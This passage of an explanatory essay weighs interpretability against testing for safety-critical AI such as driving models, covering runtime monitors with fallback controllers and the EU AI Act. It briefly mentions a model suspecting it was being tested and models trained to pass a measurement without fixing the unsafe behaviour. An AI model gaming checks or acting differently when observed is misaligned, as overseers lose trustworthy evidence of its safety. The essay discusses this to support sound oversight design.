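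In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings, or to get good decisions from clinicians and models together. When a model brakes a car by itself, the concern about joint decisions disappears, because nobody reads the model's explanation before the brakes go on, but the concern about new settings becomes more serious.

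The comparison with medicine also has limits. Researchers can count deaths and recoveries among a few thousand patients in a drug trial, but no trial of practical length will reveal a failure that happens once in a billion hours. Every tablet of a drug also contains the same substance, whereas a retrained model is more like a new drug than another tablet. The medical argument therefore supports deploying a well-tested diagnostic model much better than deploying a model that flies an airliner.

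### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

People can't fully explain their own decisions either. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it, yet the authorities license them after a short test. Some philosophers conclude that demanding more from machines is a double standard.

There are good reasons to hold models to a stricter standard, though. A model's strange habit can affect every car in a fleet on the same day, rather than just one driver's car. Examiners also have enough experience of other people not to worry that a learner who stops at red lights has confused the lights with the car in front, but GTRS, the driving planner, may have learned something like that. And inspectors can record and change a model's activations, which nobody can do with a learner driver. These reasons don't justify demanding a complete explanation, which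 isn't available for either people or large models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, who make the parking comparison in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argue that a complete explanation is probably impossible. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and an explanation that a person can grasp might take up a paragraph, so it has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to interpretability research's poor record. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion parameters used for one task, and their account fitted less well when the task's format changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different data set. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and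 want the field to receive fewer resources.

They still support looking inside models, but prefer to study patterns across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule. Their argument about length counts against a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out answering narrower questions. Whether a model's braking depends on the traffic light could have a short answer even if a full description of the model would be very long.

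They also judged the returns in May 2025, before Anthropic's 2026 estimate of how often Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested. That estimate is a modest but useful return, since the model's written remarks alone couldn't provide it.

### What waiting costs

Delaying a system that would prevent deaths means more people die in the meantime. Suppose a driverless fleet would prevent 40 deaths a year and an analysis would delay it by six months. The delay would lead to 20 more deaths. If the analysis has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault that testing would miss, the delay is worthwhile only if that fault would kill more than 400 people before anyone corrected it. That is unlikely for a taxi company that starts with a few cars and can recall them overnight, but a fault that spread through a power grid might kill that many.

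Waymo's own figures imply that its cars now avoid three or four crashes with serious injuries a month, compared with human drivers covering the same distance. But Waymo learned this by putting the cars on the road. Before a first release nobody knows whether a system will save lives, so a delay could either cause deaths or prevent them. Companies can partly avoid this dilemma by analysing the model while a small fleet is operating, and adding cars as they learn more. They can't do this with a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

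### Evidence in proportion to the harm

Regulators already ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Aviation uses levels from A to D, and under the new American banking guidance, checks should match a model's risk. This keeps the burden off harmless uses, such as advice on cruising altitude, but it doesn't settle what kind of evidence is enough for the most dangerous ones. European aviation authorities have avoided that question for now by not accepting machine learning at levels A and B.

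A regulator could instead name the questions an analysis must answer. For a driving model, one question might be whether suppressing the representation of a red light stops the car from braking on an empty road. This would partly meet Amodei's objection that nobody knows what a law should require. The regulator should accept any method that answers the question, because a behavioural test may be cheaper. For example, it would often be enough to place a red light on an empty road in a simulator.

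Such a rule covers only dangers somebody has named. Companies could also train their models to pass the measurement without fixing the behaviour. The Qualcomm model illustrates the risk, since training it to report the colour of the traffic light didn't stop it from planning paths past the stop line at some red lights.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can protect against some unforeseen faults by pairing the model with a monitor and a fallback controller. The model drives until it issues a command that would leave the fallback controller unable to bring the car to safety. The monitor then rejects that command, and the fallback controller takes over.

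Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead. The fallback controller can only brake, which slows the car by 6 metres per second every second. From a speed of *v*, the car needs *v*²/12 metres to stop. The monitor checks a new command every half-second.

| Command for the next half-second | Distance covered first | Braking distance afterwards | Total | Decision |
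| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the speed | 10.0 m | 33.3 m | 43.3 m | Allow |
| Speed up by 2 m/s each second | 10.3 m | 36.8 m | 47.0 m | Reject |

If the car can stop now, and the monitor allows only commands after which the car can still stop, then the car can always stop. The proof relies on the laws of motion and working brakes. It holds whatever the model has learned, even if it has learned to steer into the obstacle.

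However, the monitor has to detect the obstacle. Like a reactor's protection system, it needs its own sensor, such as radar, separate from the model's. The proof also assumes that the obstacle doesn't move, so it fails if a child runs into the road ten metres ahead. A monitor that assumed children might appear anywhere would hardly let the car move. False alarms are also dangerous because sudden braking can cause a crash from behind. Uber delayed its test car's emergency response because of false alarms.

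The fallback also has to be safe in the circumstances. A reactor can shut down safely if its cooling keeps working, and an aircraft on approach can usually climb away and try again. A trading firm can switch its model off, but if many firms do so during a crisis, sellers may find no buyers. Understanding the model matters most in cases like this, where no simple controller can take over safely.

### What the EU AI Act requires

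The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe a system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The Act doesn't make representation analysis a condition of use.

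The Act also requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A company could meet much of this with good test results, clear instructions and a stop button, without understanding what the model has learned. Rudin noticed a similar gap in the EU's earlier data protection law, which is unclear about whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

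The high-risk uses include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. They also include models that assess people's creditworthiness, but not trading models. The Act leaves cars, aircraft, trains and ships largely to the laws for those sectors, though lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new rules for them. The evidence required for a landing system or a driving model therefore depends mainly on aviation and vehicle law.

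Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as power supply and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Act generally exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Regulators may therefore have to decide whether retraining a model counts as a change in its design.
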